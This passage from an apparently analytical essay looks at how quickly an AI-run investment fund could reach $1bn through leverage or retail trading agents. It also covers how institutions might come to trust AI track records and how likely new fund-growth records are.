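| $2 | 46% | 12.1 | 50% |
| $4 | 105% | 6.4 | 25% |
| $10 | 348% | 3.1 | 10% |
| $20 | 639% | 2.3 | 5% |

With $4 of positions per $1 of capital, the manager reaches $1bn without outside investors about as fast as it would with them on the ordinary path at 50%, and it owns the full $1bn. Above $20 of positions per $1 of capital, more borrowing slows growth.

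The bottom rows are unrealistic for most strategies. No sensible bank would finance $20 of ordinary shares on $1 of capital. The formula assumes that the manager can adjust positions continuously while prices move smoothly, but in a crash, prices jump and many investors try to sell at once. The manager would also need to know its true Sharpe ratio. If the ratio were 0.5 instead of 2, $10 of positions per $1 of capital would produce no growth, and larger positions would shrink the fund.

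Lenders can also pull out faster than investors, as Situational Awareness found in July 2026. So borrowing lets a fund's total assets grow faster than investors add capital, but a fund that relies on it may not keep those assets for long.

### Trust in AI records

Private individuals already trust AI more than pension funds do. Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds* (2026) describes Americans who build trading programs with AI and hand their portfolios to AI agents. The start-up Catalyst has raised $30m to build such agents (Garfinkle, *Sequoia-backed Catalyst raises $30 million to build AI trading agents*, 2026). That money funds the company and is not for the agents to invest. But if a million customers each let an agent trade $1,000, the agents would be trading $1bn with no money from institutional allocators.

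ARK and DoubleLine grew fast by selling to the public, and an AI could do the same. But each user of a trading agent can give it different instructions and switch it off at any time, so a popular agent resembles a million small accounts with the same adviser more than one manager with $1bn. If all those accounts tried to make the same trade, they would also be limited by how much money that trade could absorb.

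Institutions might also learn to trust AI records sooner because an AI, unlike a human manager, can be copied exactly. They could give the copy fresh data every day and watch its decisions before investing anything. If its strategy makes thousands of independent trades, this test could produce strong evidence within months. Testing the AI on past data would help much less, because its training data may show which companies later did well.

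An AI's track record can also become outdated in a way that a human manager's mostly doesn't, because firms replace their models often and a new model may trade quite differently. Craib says Numerai designed its process to evolve as AI improves. That should help its returns, but it also means the record since 2019 partly reflects decisions by models that Numerai no longer uses. Three more years of trading usually make a human manager's record more convincing, but if an AI changes every six months, an allocator might sensibly give most weight to the last six months, which is too short a period to show much unless the Sharpe ratio is very high.

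Trust in AI-run funds could fall as well as rise. No large AI-run fund has yet had a public disaster that investors blamed on the AI. The first such disaster would probably make allocators more cautious about all other AI-run funds, even those that work very differently.

### How long will the record stand?

The fastest case on record is only the fastest so far. If new funds keep opening under similar conditions, the chance that one of the next *m* funds beats the best of the previous *n* is

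*chance = m ÷ (n + m)*

About 12,000 hedge funds have probably opened since Michael Burry started Scion in 2000. At 500 launches a year, the chance of a new record is about 4% in any one year and 29% over ten years. These odds don't measure how large the new record would be.

Conditions will probably change, mostly in ways that make records easier to break. The industry has grown, investors move money more easily, and a skilled AI might produce returns that no past fund has matched. An AI that matched Situational Awareness's returns across many markets, without heavy borrowing, would have a much better case to put to investors.

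There is also plenty of money for such a fund to attract. Investors offered Millennium alone more than $30bn in 2026. An unknown AI couldn't expect much of this in its first year, because many of these investors have rules about a fund's age and size that apply however high its returns are. But a few bold family offices could provide the first billion, and a fund sold to the public could raise several times that in a year. DoubleLine did so with returns that a very good AI might easily beat.
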